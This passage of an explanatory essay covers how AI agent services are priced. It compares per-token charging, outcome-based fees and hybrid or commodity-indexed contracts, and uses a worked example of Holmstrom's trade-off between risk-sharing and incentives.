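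*The Case for Token-Based Pricing*, a newsletter article, compares charging by the token to a contractor's hourly rate for an unfamiliar project. Neither side knows how long the work will take, so they price what they can measure. The buyer may not know what success is worth either, because AI agents often do things that nobody has done or measured before. A price per token at least keeps the provider's revenue in line with its costs.

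That stability is only partial. BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* (2025) warns that vendors' revenue may fall along with the cost of models unless usage grows very quickly. In *You Are Not a Model Don't Price Per Token*, the investment firm a16z opposes per-token prices as the default, but accepts that companies may need to pass on token costs when a customer's use of models is unusually expensive or volatile. It suggests that other work could have a few price levels customers understand, such as one for a small bug fix and a higher one for a feature spanning several files. Such levels would also give the provider less reason to refuse harder jobs.

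### Combining the two

A mixed price can share the risk, but it weakens the reward for success. Suppose a job costs the provider either $4 or $8, with equal probability, and succeeds 80% of the time. The provider could charge $10 per success, or $4 per job plus $5 per success.

| | $10 for success | $4 per job plus $5 for success |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | $8 | $8 |
| Average profit | $2 | $2 |
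| Profit if an expensive job fails | −$8 | −$4 |
| Extra revenue from a 10-point higher chance of success | $1.00 | $0.50 |

A provider that could raise the chance of success by ten percentage points for an extra 60 cents would do so under the pure outcome price but not under the mixed one. This is Holmstrom's trade-off between protecting the repairman from bad luck and giving him a reason to take care.

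Dalmia (2026), in *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that pure outcome pricing exposes providers to catastrophic computing costs. She proposes a formula adapted from long-term contracts for liquefied natural gas:

$$P = \sum_i \alpha_i C_i + \beta V + \gamma.$$

The terms $C_i$ cover several suppliers' infrastructure costs, $V$ is the value of the result, and $\gamma$ is a fixed platform charge. The effect on effort depends on how the contract measures the costs. If it bases them on market prices for an agreed amount of computing, the provider keeps whatever it saves by using less. If it bases them on the computing the provider actually uses, the provider has less reason to economise, as under partial cost reimbursement in procurement.

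The result may also depend on the customer's staff. A programmer who reviews an AI agent's work carelessly can turn a good attempt into a failure, and the provider loses its fee through no fault of its own. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a company that pays the provider 20% of the value of verified software fixes and gives its own employee a bonus of 10%, so the employee also has a stake in the result. The study reports the provider's revenue before subtracting computing costs, so those figures can't show whether the provider would profit.

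Outcomes may become easier to measure. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, expect consultants' use of AI to make their work more efficient but, at first, harder for clients to judge. As AI agents become part of a client's own operations, they could record results that the client previously couldn't track.

Even then, many customers may not get to choose how they pay. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if providers compete mainly on performance, charging for computation may remain the norm. If a few providers dominate and charge near-monopoly prices, only customers with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by results. Payment by results could also spread simply because customers like it, and several prominent providers already promote it.
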